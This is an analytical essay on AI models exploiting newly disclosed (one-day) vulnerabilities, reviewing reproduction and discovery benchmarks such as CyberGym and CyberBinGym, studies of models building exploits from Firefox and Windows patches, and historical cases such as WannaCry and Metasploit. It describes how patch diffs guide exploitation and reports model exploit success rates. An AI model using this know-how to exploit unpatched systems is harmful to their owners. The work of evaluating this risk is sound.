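# AI exploitation of newly disclosed vulnerabilities as a threat in its own right, and what reproduction tests should measure

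## One-day vulnerabilities and the tests built from them

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner does not allow, such as run the attacker's commands or hand over private files. When the software's maker learns of one, it normally writes a fix, or patch, and publishes an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. The patch closes the flaw only on systems whose owners install it. On all other systems the flaw stays open, and security researchers call it a one-day vulnerability. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a publicly disclosed flaw that has not yet been patched in a particular system, so the same flaw can be a one-day on one server but not on another that has the patch. The industry more often uses "n-day" for the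 same idea, where N is the number of days since disclosure.

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that attackers can use before the maker knows of it or has released a fix. Definitions differ slightly. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, uses the term only for flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. The security firm Mandiant counts any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available, whether or not the maker already knew of it. A flaw exploited while the maker is still working on a fix is therefore a zero-day by Mandiant's definition but not by the study's.

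Disclosed flaws usually carry a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each number refers to one specific vulnerability, so a software maker and a hospital's IT department can be sure they mean the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, the organisations that assign the numbers can do so before a flaw is publicly disclosed.

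A proof of concept is an input that triggers a flaw, for example by crashing the program, without giving anyone control. A working exploit uses the flaw to gain something an attacker wants. The distinction matters because many writers call either one a "PoC exploit", and readers may then assume that a test that counts crashes is counting break-ins.

### The dates in a flaw's life

After somebody finds a flaw, several events follow, each with its own date. The fix appears in the source code, if the source is public. The maker releases a version that contains the fix. The advisory comes out. Somebody publishes an exploit, and somebody observes a first attack. Finally, the owner of each system installs the fix, on a date that varies between systems. The patch gap is the time between the fix becoming public and its installation on a given system.

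CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, uses a similar list of six events: the vendor becomes aware, the public becomes aware, a fix is ready, the fix is in place, an exploit is public, and attacks have been observed. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* treats the last two as separate events and assumes no causal order between them. An attacker may hold a private exploit for months and has good reason to hide it. Outsiders nearly always infer that an exploit exists from its publication or from an attack, so the recorded date of a "first attack" is the latest date on which attacks could have begun.

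In the textbook order, a fix is released, an advisory is published, and users install the fix, with exploits and attacks coming later. Real cases can depart from this order. Attackers sometimes find the flaw first. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that, of 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant examined, 97 were first exploited as zero-days. A company that runs its own software as an online service can fix a flaw without public notice, and some makers also ship fixes to customers without announcing them.

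Open-source development adds another reason, because developers often commit a fix to a public repository before they tell anyone what it is for. Anthropic's study found a median of 19 days between public fix and release for a set of Firefox patches. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between fix and CVE publication on a much larger scale. It took the 359,627 records in the CVE catalogue on 22 June 2026, kept those that link to a patch on GitHub, and retrieved the patches for 26,803. In 97.1% of these, the earliest fixing commit came before publication of the CVE record. The median lead was 18 days and the mean 147, so a minority of fixes must have been committed long before the record appeared. The sample covers about 7% of the catalogue and leans heavily towards open-source projects. A commit's date can also be earlier than the day outsiders could first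 read it, which would make the true gap somewhat shorter.

In two cases from 2026, a proof of concept or exploit appeared on the day of disclosure or before the planned date. *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026), by the security firm Calif, reports that the fixed version, advisory and CVE number for a flaw in the nginx web server were all published on 24 March. The same day, an AI system that monitors public commits read the change and produced a crashing proof of concept. The second case, Dirty Frag, is a flaw in the Linux kernel that Hyunwoo Kim reported privately on 30 April, with disclosure due on 12 May. According to The Record's *Dirty Frag*, an unrelated party published an exploit on 7 May, and Kim released his own write-up that day, saying that no patch or CVE existed.

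| Event | nginx flaw | Dirty Frag |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to the maintainers | 10 March | 30 April |
| Fix in public source code | 24 March | on or before 7 May |
| Outsider's code based on the fix | 24 March (crash only) | 7 May (exploit) |
| Public description of the flaw | 24 March | 7 May, planned for 12 May |
| First fixed versions for users | 24 March | by 8 May |

The early exploit raised the question of whether somebody had leaked Dirty Frag from inside the private process. In *Re: Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, James (2026) quotes and endorses a message from the developer of one of the exploits, who explained that he had worked from a fix already visible in the kernel's public development code and had not known the planned date. His account is compatible with Kim's remark if "patch" means an update that ordinary users can install. For a day or so, those users faced something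 very like a zero-day because they had nothing to install, but the skill used to produce this exploit was reading a public fix.

CERT/CC also ranks the possible orders of events. It prefers that fixes be in place before attacks begin. It wants the public to know about a vulnerability before exploits circulate, because system owners mostly have to act for themselves and can't do so until they hear about it, though attackers can read the public notices too.

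### Why a fix gives the flaw away

To close a flaw, a developer has to change the code that contains it. Anyone who compares the software before and after the update (a patch diff) can see where that code is, which greatly reduces the search. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 historical flaws from 188 open-source projects; the median fix changed seven lines in one file, while the median codebase had 387,491 lines in 1,117 files. The changed lines often show what the flaw was as well as where, because many of these fixes add a missing check on a length or a value.

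A person with the diff still has to notice that a commit closes a security hole, since developers do not always label it. Tran and colleagues point out that a diff may not show how an outsider's input could reach the faulty code, and that an attempt fails if the input's length or structure is slightly wrong. In their sample, 70.2% of the patches came without test files, which might have shown the triggering conditions. Language models now do much of this work. The best version of Tran and colleagues' system produced a valid proof of concept for 85.3% of 190 JavaScript flaws when given the fix and the surrounding code, but no vulnerability report.

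Closed-source software reveals less to attackers than open-source software. Its maker publishes only compiled programs, and compilation removes variable names, types, comments and the structure of the source (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *CyberBinGym*). Analysts have to reconstruct the program's behaviour with tools that make mistakes. Updates also bundle unrelated changes. The old and new programs in CyberBinGym's pairs differ by a median of 1,003 source lines, compared with seven for CyberGym's isolated fixes. The maker also exposes nothing before the update ships, so attackers don't get the early warning that a public commit would give them.

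CyberBinGym tests how much protection this gives against current models. Wijayadi and colleagues tested AI agents (language models that run tools and act on the results) on 100 pairs of compiled programs, one vulnerable and one patched, with no source code and no description of the flaw. The strongest agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6, produced an input that triggered the right flaw in 88 tasks and a working exploit in 20. The corresponding counts were 85 and 6 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and 64 and 0 for Kimi Code with Kimi K3. On a subset of 20 tasks, access to the patched program raised Codex's exploits from two to five, which is a small sample but a change in the expected direction. Compilation therefore no longer hides most of these flaws, although producing an exploit remains much harder than triggering a crash. However, all 53 projects behind the tasks are open source, so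 a model may have seen their code in training, which is less likely for a closed-source product.

### Reproduction tests

Fixed and documented flaws are convenient test material. In a reproduction test, researchers rebuild the vulnerable version of a program in an isolated environment and give a model some of the public information about the flaw. The model then has to trigger or exploit the flaw, and a separate program checks the result. The reproduction score is the share of flaws on which the model succeeds.

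CyberGym is the best-known example. Its flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that bombards open-source programs with random inputs and records what breaks. In the main setting the model receives the source code from before the fix, a runnable copy of the program, and a short text description with a median length of 24 words. It can submit an input, watch what happens and try again. Wang and colleagues compile the programs with sanitizers, added checks that stop the program with an error report when it misuses memory. If *V* is the vulnerable version and *F* the fixed one, an input *p* passes under this rule:

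pass(*p*) = 1 if *p* crashes *V* and does not crash *F*; otherwise 0.

The comparison with *F* is meant to exclude crashes unrelated to the flaw in question, but it does so imperfectly. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, note that several fixes may separate *V* from *F*, so that an input for a different flaw can pass, and that an incomplete fix can cause a correct input to be rejected. They examined one full run by the model GLM-5.3, in which 1,286 of the 1,507 tasks passed, a score of 85.3%. When they also required evidence that the input had hit the intended flaw, the score fell to 78.8%. A language model made many of the judgements about whether it had, and Ding and Wu want independent validation, but the correction is modest compared with the rise since 2025, when the best result Wang and colleagues reported was 22.0%, for GPT-5 on a subset of 300 tasks.

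An agent passes a CyberGym test by causing a crash. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is more demanding. It gives agents 40 web applications with critical flaws and requires them to achieve one of eight attack goals, such as reading secret files, changing a database or logging in as administrator. An automatic grader inside each target checks whether they succeeded.

Tests also differ in how much they give the model. CyberGym has four levels. Level 0 provides only the vulnerable code, and Level 1, the main setting, adds a description of the vulnerability. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and Level 3 adds the patch and the fixed code, which an attacker would have after a public fix. *ReproBench* (2026), which covers the software inside internet-connected devices, provides only a CVE number, so the model must also build the test environment. Across 450 runs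 on 30 flaws, the most common failure was that models attacked a simulation they had written themselves instead of the real software. The ready-made vulnerable copy that most reproduction tests provide is therefore a considerable help.

### Discovery tests

Discovery tests, in which the model isn't told that a particular flaw exists or where to look, are harder to score. *SWE-Test* (2026) points out that the complete set of flaws in a codebase is unknown. The share of known flaws that a model finds is therefore a biased measure, because the model gets no credit for finding a real flaw that isn't on the list. The alternative is to run models on current software and have people check the results. Wang and colleagues did this with 431 projects. They manually confirmed 22 distinct zero-days from the 56 crashes GPT-5 caused, and 7 from the 16 crashes GPT-4.1 caused.

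Other designs fall in between. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks in which agents must find a historical flaw on their own, trigger it, and then repair it. CVE-Bench runs the same 40 applications in a "one-day" setting, where the agent gets the published description of the flaw, and a "zero-day" setting, where it does not. The flaws are public in both settings, so "zero-day" describes what the agent is told. Even without the description, an agent told to attack an application can guess that it has a flaw.

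Comparing runs with and without a vulnerability's description shows how much the description helps. Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifteen flaws and up to five attempts at each. It exploited 87% of them with the CVE description and 7% (one flaw) without it. GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in a third of the cases without the description, so the drop does not only reflect failures to find the flaw. On CyberGym, GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with a description and 3.5% from the code alone. These are old models, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

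Wang and colleagues nevertheless call CyberGym a "reliable proxy" for real-world cyber capability, because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 at both reproducing known vulnerabilities and finding zero-days. Two models are weak evidence of a correlation, and an assessor concerned with unknown flaws has good reason to discount a high reproduction score, because the model was given descriptions and patches. But software makers publish that kind of material, so attackers have it too. Is a score like GLM-5.3's only a weak sign of skill at discovery, or is it direct evidence of a separate danger to every system that has not yet installed the fix?

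## Why attacks on disclosed flaws are a danger without any zero-day discovery

An AI model that turns published fixes into exploits can help attackers even if it never finds an unknown flaw. A high reproduction score can therefore be evidence of a separate danger, whatever it indicates about discovery. The argument has five premises:

1. Many systems stay unpatched for days, weeks or months after a fix becomes public.
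2. The fix and its advisory show roughly where the flaw is, so attackers have far less code to search.
3. Until recently, turning a fix into a working exploit was slow work that few people could do.
4. AI models now do this work quickly and cheaply.
5. Owners do not install fixes correspondingly faster.

If all five premises hold, working exploits become available sooner, for more flaws and to more people, while many systems are still vulnerable. Harm can then rise even though the model has discovered no new flaws. Concluding that harm *will* rise requires a sixth premise, that a shortage of exploits was holding some attackers back and that they will use the new ones. Much of the disagreement is about this premise.

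The evidence that exploits were scarce is indirect. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* found that about 4.1% of CVE numbers had public exploit code within 365 days. Difficulty may be one reason the figure is so low, but few people have cause to write an exploit for an obscure program, and attackers keep some exploits private. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 disclosed flaws took a month or more to exploit.

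Xiao and colleagues' experiments are the most detailed evidence for premise 4. They gave models the public code changes for 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours. They also tested 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, giving the models compiled programs but no source code. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 built two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones.

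Xiao and colleagues go further than their experiments support when they conclude that a lone operator without special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Specialists had built the test environment and prepared the compiled code for analysis, and the model failed on 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. Anthropic was also testing its own product, although CyberBinGym, which other researchers ran, provides similar evidence, with 20 working exploits.

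Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service they regard as fast, as their example for premise 5. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. This premise could stop being true. Mozilla has already moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, but more frequent releases help only the people who install them.

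### The argument in 2008

Security specialists compared patched and unpatched programs by hand long before language models existed. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) describes the flaw behind Blaster, a worm that spread across Windows computers in 2003. The people who found the flaw refused to publish details, so the post's author, who was writing detection rules for a security product, worked with colleagues to reconstruct it from Microsoft's patch and build a proof of concept they could write a rule against. By 2008, according to the post, security companies and criminal groups did this regularly, and somebody probably had a working exploit for a major new flaw within 24 hours of the patch.

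Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, asked whether a program could do the same work by itself. If *V* is the vulnerable program, *F* the fixed one, and φ a rule that labels each run of a program safe or unsafe, the task is to find an input *x* for which:

φ(*V*(*x*)) = unsafe and φ(*F*(*x*)) = safe.

CyberGym's pass rule has the same form and treats a crash as the sign of an unsafe run. Brumley and colleagues' system used an existing tool to list the checks a patch had added. For each one, it worked out the conditions an input must meet to reach the check and fail it, then used a solver to search for such an input. The old program lacks the check, so it should mishandle the input, and a final run tested whether it did.

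The system succeeded on all five Microsoft programs in the evaluation. With the fastest of three variants for each program, the whole process took between 28 seconds and just over six minutes. The researchers knew of no public exploit for three of the flaws. Five programs are too few to show how often the method would work, and the method only covers flaws that developers fix by adding a check. The paper uses "exploit" for any input that is unsafe under φ. One of the five inputs exposed protected files and another froze the whole system. The other three at first only crashed the program, and the researchers had to launch them repeatedly before one attempt gained control.

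Brumley and colleagues were mainly worried about how Microsoft distributed patches. An earlier study had found that about 24 hours passed before 80% of the computers using Windows Update had checked for a new patch. An attacker who received the patch first and needed only minutes to build an exploit could attack the remaining computers before their owners had any chance to protect them. The paper discusses three remedies:

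- **Obfuscation.** The maker adds many meaningless changes to the update, so that the real one is hard to find. Brumley and colleagues doubted that anyone could tell how much would be enough, and too much might slow the program down.
- **Encryption.** The maker sends everyone an encrypted patch and later broadcasts a short key, so that all computers can install it at the same moment. Computers that are offline miss the key, and everyone else has to wait for a fix that already exists.
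- **Faster distribution.** Computers pass the patch to one another instead of queuing for a central server. The researchers did not know whether this would be fast enough.

Obfuscating patches looks like a weaker defense than it once did. The updates in CyberBinGym mix each fix with many unrelated changes, and the strongest agent still triggered most of the flaws. Those changes were ordinary development work, not deliberate camouflage, but the result shows that current models can search through a lot of irrelevant material. Encryption cannot protect open-source projects that commit their fixes in public. Encryption and faster distribution also help only during the hours before a computer receives the patch, but much of today's exposure comes later, in the days or weeks before somebody installs it.

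Practitioners were divided about how much the paper changed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *The Patch Window is Gone* described it as part of an existing trend, since one of the centre's staff had earlier shown the time between patch and exploit shrinking to a few days. Errata Security thought the result was overstated. Its post divides the work into five steps: find what changed, work out which inputs make the old code fail, get such an input to the faulty code, use the fault to take control of the program, and adapt the exploit to different versions of the program. Errata Security argued that the paper automated only the second step, which usually takes a couple of minutes, while the fourth can take days.

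Ollmann (2008), in a post also titled *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, objected on economic grounds that a reliable tool would need skilled reverse engineers to build it and to rework it whenever software makers changed their patching methods. The same people could already write exploits by hand fast enough to satisfy their employers. Exploits sold within hours of a patch did fetch rising prices, while those sold a day or two later were worth very little, but Ollmann still thought it unlikely that automatic generation would change the overall threat.

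Both objections are weaker against language models. In the Windows tests, Mythos Preview went from the patch to full control of the machine, which covers the first four of Errata Security's steps, although only on one version of the target. An attacker also no longer has to build or maintain a specialised tool, because AI companies sell access to general models they develop for other purposes.

### WannaCry and the leaked exploit

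On 14 March 2017, Microsoft published MS17-010, a fix for flaws in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. About a month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of hacking tools. According to Rapid7's *Metasploit the power of the community and EternalBlue* (2017), the tools were allegedly from the US National Security Agency, and one of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw that MS17-010 had fixed. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, WannaCry began to spread between computers using EternalBlue, locking the files on each machine and demanding a ransom.

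WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England's National Health Service, the attack infected or disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts and infected 595 general practices. Five hospitals had to divert emergency patients, and NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The damage could have been greater if a security researcher had not found and activated a "kill switch" on the evening of the attack.

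The health service's central IT body had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the fix. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed it. This is strong evidence for premise 1. The attackers did not have to discover a flaw, and the leak supplied the exploit, so the attack also shows how much harm can follow when attackers get a ready exploit for a flaw that many owners have not patched.

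EternalBlue existed before Microsoft's patch, so the case does not show that attackers could have built the exploit from the patch. EternalBlue's developers were also presumably among the most capable in the world. WannaCry was unusually destructive because the flaw let it spread without anyone clicking on anything, which most flaws don't allow. An AI-built exploit for an ordinary web application flaw would not have that effect.

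### What "independent" means

To say that this threat is independent of zero-day discovery is to make a limited claim. Let *D* be a model's ability to discover unknown flaws, *E* its ability to exploit disclosed ones, and *H*(*D*, *E*) the expected harm from attackers who use it. The claim is that:

*H*(0, *E*₂) > *H*(0, *E*₁) whenever *E*₂ > *E*₁.

A model that discovers no flaws itself still adds to the harm if it gets better at exploiting those that others have found and published. Others must still discover flaws, because otherwise there would be no fixes to study.

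Models that are good at exploiting disclosed flaws may often be good at finding new ones too, since both require reading code and understanding how it fails. But a model can be much better at one than the other. Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent exploited most of its test flaws when given a description, but only one without, so an assessor who looked only at discovery would have rated it as nearly harmless.

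A model looking for unknown flaws has to search a whole program without knowing whether there is anything to find. A model working from a fix avoids most of that search, and it can check its progress by running the old and new versions side by side.

Zero-day and one-day exploits are also likely to have different users. A zero-day exploit keeps its value only while the flaw stays secret, so an attacker has reason to save it for important targets. A one-day exploit loses value as organisations install the fix, so an attacker has reason to use it soon and against many systems. One-day exploits therefore suit criminals who will attack any victim they can reach, which makes small organisations with slow IT departments more likely to suffer.

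Owners can defend against one-day attacks by installing the fix, or by disconnecting or shielding the system until they do. In the WannaCry case, the National Audit Office found that better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected organisations whether or not they had patched. Firewalls can stop some zero-day attacks too, but owners facing one have no fix to install and usually don't know which system to shield. So software makers have to find the flaw before attackers do, or make whole classes of flaws harder to exploit. Xiao and colleagues recommend doing the latter with memory-safe programming languages and built-in protections, which would also help against one-day attacks.

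Discovery and reproduction are better seen as two ends of a scale of how much the attacker knows at the start than as separate abilities. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what it concerned. The flaw was still a zero-day under the definition used here, because no public fix existed. But the hint made the agents' work more like a reproduction test with a very short description than a blind search.

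AI discovery also adds to the supply of disclosed flaws, and each resulting fix gives attackers something new to study, so *H* depends on how the two abilities combine. Intel 471's *How much does Anthropic's Mythos change enterprise security* describes a two-week collaboration in which Anthropic and Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to identify 112 issues in Firefox, 22 of which received CVE numbers. LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 companies access to Mythos, led to the discovery of more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly its first month.

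Defensive discovery still makes owners who patch quickly safer, because an attacker might otherwise have found the flaw first. But for owners who patch slowly, the maker's fix can turn a flaw nobody knew about into one that anyone with a capable model can exploit. More fixes also mean more work for IT departments that are already behind.

### Few disclosed flaws are ever attacked

Grossman (2026), in *The AI Vulnerability Surge That Doesn't Change a Thing*, argues that attackers have never been short of exploits. He puts the share of CVEs ever exploited at 1–2%. Companies carry long backlogs of unpatched flaws, most of which never cause them any harm. Criminals, he writes, run businesses that reuse whatever already works, so their choice of flaws is what limits attacks. His objection denies the sixth premise, so it would stand even if the first five were true.

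Grossman works for a security company with a product to sell, but his central observation is sound. An assessor should not treat every flaw that a model can exploit as a future attack. However, attackers who weigh returns also respond to costs. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, defines the flaws that matter as those that attackers can reach at a price they are willing to pay. As exploits become cheaper, some flaws that were not worth attacking will become worth it. AI discovery is also adding so many new CVEs that the number of attacks could rise even if the share of CVEs that attackers exploit falls, as Grossman expects.

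Data on past attacks fit this reply. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, which covers flaws published up to 2017, found that exploitation was seven times as likely when exploit code existed. Kenna Security's 2021 volume in the same series looked only at exploited flaws. About a third of them had exploit code, and these saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the others, across six times as many organisations.

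These correlations may not be causal, because people write exploits for flaws that look useful, and attackers would have favoured many of those flaws anyway. Attackers can also exploit flaws without public code, though estimates of how often they do so differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *Publicly available exploit code* reports on a study of 473 flaws exploited in 2019, in which public code probably preceded the attacks in about 70% of cases, whereas only a third of those in the 2021 volume had any public code.

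Kenna Security's comparison of timing is more informative. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks took place an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. Detection rules tended to appear later in these cases, so the analysts' alternative explanation, that defenders had noticed the attacks sooner, is unlikely to account for the gap. Organisations also took longer to fix flaws whose exploits came first, an average of 63 days compared with 53 for the others. The two groups of flaws may still differ in how attractive they were to attackers, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that exploit availability has no effect. Grossman's objection lowers the estimate of added harm, perhaps by a great deal, but not to zero.

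### Skilled groups already strike before disclosure

States and the best criminal groups do not have to wait for a patch. CEPA, a foreign-policy research institute, says state attackers have already broken into leading research facilities and critical infrastructure, and that it is unclear how much worse tools like Mythos will make things. Mandiant's count of zero-days also shows that many attacks begin before there is any fix to study. This is an objection to premise 3, because exploits were never slow to build or scarce for groups that could afford the right staff.

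The objection largely holds for those groups. They can already build exploits from patches, although a model that does this may let their specialists cover more flaws. But premise 3 also concerns everyone else. If Xiao and colleagues' cost estimate is roughly right, a criminal with a few thousand dollars and access to a strong enough model can get an exploit that previously required a rare specialist.

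A flaw can also still cause harm after a skilled group has used it in a zero-day attack. In Kenna Security's data, sensors detected attacks on 17% of exploited flaws on the first day that detection rules existed. That day accounted for less than 0.2% of all recorded attacks, and the rest were spread over the following months. The sensors could not see attacks that took place before the rules existed, so the early share is probably somewhat higher. But most of the recorded attacks came later, when exploits that were easier to obtain could bring in new attackers. An assessor should therefore ask whose abilities a model would improve, and expect the largest change among attackers of moderate or low skill.

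### An exploit is only one step of an attack

Attackers also have to find vulnerable systems, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Once inside, they have to reach something worth stealing or locking. Any of these steps can hold an attack back even if the premises about exploit-building are true, so this is an objection to premise 6, like Grossman's.

None of the 16 exploits in the experiments would by itself let a stranger break into a company from the internet. Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox's JavaScript engine as a standalone program, but in a real browser, exploiting that engine is only the first step in a longer attack. All 21 Windows flaws require the attacker to already be able to run code on the machine.

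A simple sum shows how much the objection can concede. If *t*ₑ is the time needed to obtain an exploit and *t*ᵣ the time for everything else, with one following the other, the attack begins after:

*T* = *t*ₑ + *t*ᵣ.

Developing an exploit faster can save at most *t*ₑ. WannaCry began 59 days after the fix, but EternalBlue had become public only about 31 days after it, which left 28 days for the other steps. If the attackers had produced an equivalent exploit on the day of the fix and then worked at the same pace, the attack would have come on day 28. The example is only illustrative, since nobody outside the group knows how it spent those weeks, but it shows that faster exploit development can save a lot of time even when the other steps take just as long.

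Many criminals can also already carry out the other steps of an attack. Elze describes how they buy stolen credentials, send deceptive emails and rent ready-made attack kits. For a group that has already identified victims and a way to make money from them, the exploit may be the only missing part. Even an exploit that works only from inside a machine is useful to such a group, because it can turn limited access into full control. Evidence from real attacks, such as the 2026 campaign against the print-management software PaperCut, is needed to show whether AI can take over the remaining steps too. Until that evidence is available, it is safer to treat a reproduction score as a measure of one input to an attack.

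### Metasploit did not cause a catastrophe

Metasploit is a free framework that packages exploits so that people can run them without writing any code. Security professionals use it to test their own systems, and attackers can use it too. It appeared at the end of 2003, and within a few years it contained exploits for well over a hundred flaws. The internet survived it, which a sceptic might take as evidence that easy-to-use exploits are not so dangerous.

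Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, looked for the effects of Metasploit in four years of data from a network of honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks, at about 50 sites in 30 countries. They ran Metasploit's exploits against a copy of one site in a laboratory, recorded the traffic, and searched for similar traffic in the real data. Attacks peaked within about a day of an exploit's release and died away after one or two days. The researchers had expected to find amateurs whose activity would build up gradually as news of an exploit spread. They inferred from the early peak that well-organised groups were watching for new releases and using them at once to scan large parts of the internet.

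Their method partly produced this pattern, because the main filter kept only traffic that peaked within five days of a release. A filter without that condition gave a similar burst, but from only 80 more groups of attack traces. The total number of attacks was also fairly small, although the network monitored very few addresses and would have missed attacks aimed at a particular victim. The study supports premise 6, since some attackers did use new exploits as soon as they became available, but it gives no sign of a catastrophe.

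Metasploit makes existing exploits easier to run, but a person has to write each one first. Its module for EternalBlue came out in the week after WannaCry, when the original exploit had been public for about a month. Metasploit therefore left the scarcity in premise 3 largely in place, whereas a capable AI model reduces it by writing exploits itself. In Kenna Security's *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?*, a speaker says the odds of exploitation rise from 3.7% to 37.1% when a flaw has a "weaponized" exploit, which the data scientist Jay Jacobs thinks meant a Metasploit module specifically. People choose promising flaws for such modules, so the modules cannot have caused the whole increase. An AI-built exploit that has worked once on a test machine may be less reliable than a module that many people have used and corrected.

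Elze draws a more hopeful lesson from the same period. Attackers could once use browser exploits in Metasploit and cheaply rent kits such as Blackhole. Software makers eventually made these attacks less profitable by turning firewalls on by default, removing browser plug-ins and adding protections to Windows. Elze expects something similar to happen with AI, but he thinks patch delays will become more dangerous in the meantime. The changes he describes took years, and criminals made money throughout.

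The early reaction to Mythos was similarly sceptical. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* reported in May 2026 that the alarm looked exaggerated a month after the model's release. That was early to judge, and Anthropic had given access mainly to companies using the model for defence. Metasploit's history is a better guide, and it counts against predictions of a sudden collapse. The six premises lead to a more modest conclusion, that there will be more break-ins of a familiar kind, mostly at organisations that are slow to patch.

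## How quickly disclosed flaws are attacked and patched

A model that builds an exploit in half a day speeds up attacks only if attackers would otherwise have taken longer. An assessor therefore needs a baseline for how quickly people attacked disclosed flaws without such models and how quickly owners installed the fixes. Several security companies publish time-to-exploit figures, but those for 2025 alone range from minus 7 to 120 days. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports Mandiant's estimated mean of minus 7 days. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a mean of 28.5 days and a median of 5. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 120 days for 2025 and 80 for the first half of 2026.

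These figures can all be correct, because the companies count different flaws and measure the time between different events. The table below compares them and adds an older Mandiant figure from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* and Rapid7's figures for the third quarter of 2026 from Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

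| Source and period | Flaws counted | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2018–19 | Exploited zero-days and one-days | Patch release | First known exploitation | Mean 63 days |
| Mandiant, 2025 | Exploited zero-days and one-days | Patch release | First known exploitation | Mean −7 days (estimate) |
| VulnCheck, 2025 | 884 flaws first seen exploited that year | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median 120 days; 29% by the day of publication |
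| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | 495 flaws first seen exploited in that period | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median 80 days; 23% by the day of publication |
| Rapid7, 2025 | Flaws in CISA's catalogue | Publication | Listing in the catalogue | Median 5 days; mean 28.5 days |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity | Public disclosure | Exploitation | Average 3 days; 71% within a week |

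### What a negative average means

Mandiant counts the days from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation, so the number is negative when attackers exploit the flaw before the patch comes out. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 in 2020 and early 2021, 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives means of minus 1 for 2024 and minus 7 for 2025, and attributes the figures to Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google team that works alongside Mandiant.

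A negative mean says very little about how fast attackers exploit one-days. Suppose attackers first exploit five flaws at these times, in days after the patch:

−60, 2, 5, 10, 20.

Defenders had a chance to patch four of the five flaws, which were one-days with a median of 7.5 days. The mean across all five is −4.6 days because one old zero-day outweighs the other four.

The mean is also a poor guide to changes in attackers' speed, because better forensic work can lower it more than a real doubling of speed would. If attackers became twice as fast at exploiting the four one-days, the mean would fall from −4.6 to −8.3. It would fall further, to −12.6, if their speed stayed the same but investigators discovered that the zero-day attacks had begun 100 days before the patch instead of 60.

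Mandiant's published numbers allow a rough version of this calculation. If *p* is the share of zero-days among the exploited flaws, *z* their mean and *o* the mean for one-days, then:

overall mean = *p* × *z* + (1 − *p*) × *o*.

In 2023, 97 of the 138 flaws were zero-days, and the overall mean time to exploitation was five days. The average for zero-days cannot be above zero, so if the mean covers all 138 flaws, the 41 one-days must have averaged at least 17 days, and probably much longer.

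The formula also helps to explain the fall from 32 days to 5. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024) reports that zero-days made up 61–62% of exploited flaws in earlier years and 70% in 2023. An eight-point rise lowers the overall mean by 8% of the difference between *o* and *z*, so that difference would have to be nearly a year to produce the whole 27-day fall, which is hard to believe. The larger share of zero-days probably explains part of the fall, and Help Net Security reports that Mandiant also found attackers exploiting one-days sooner.

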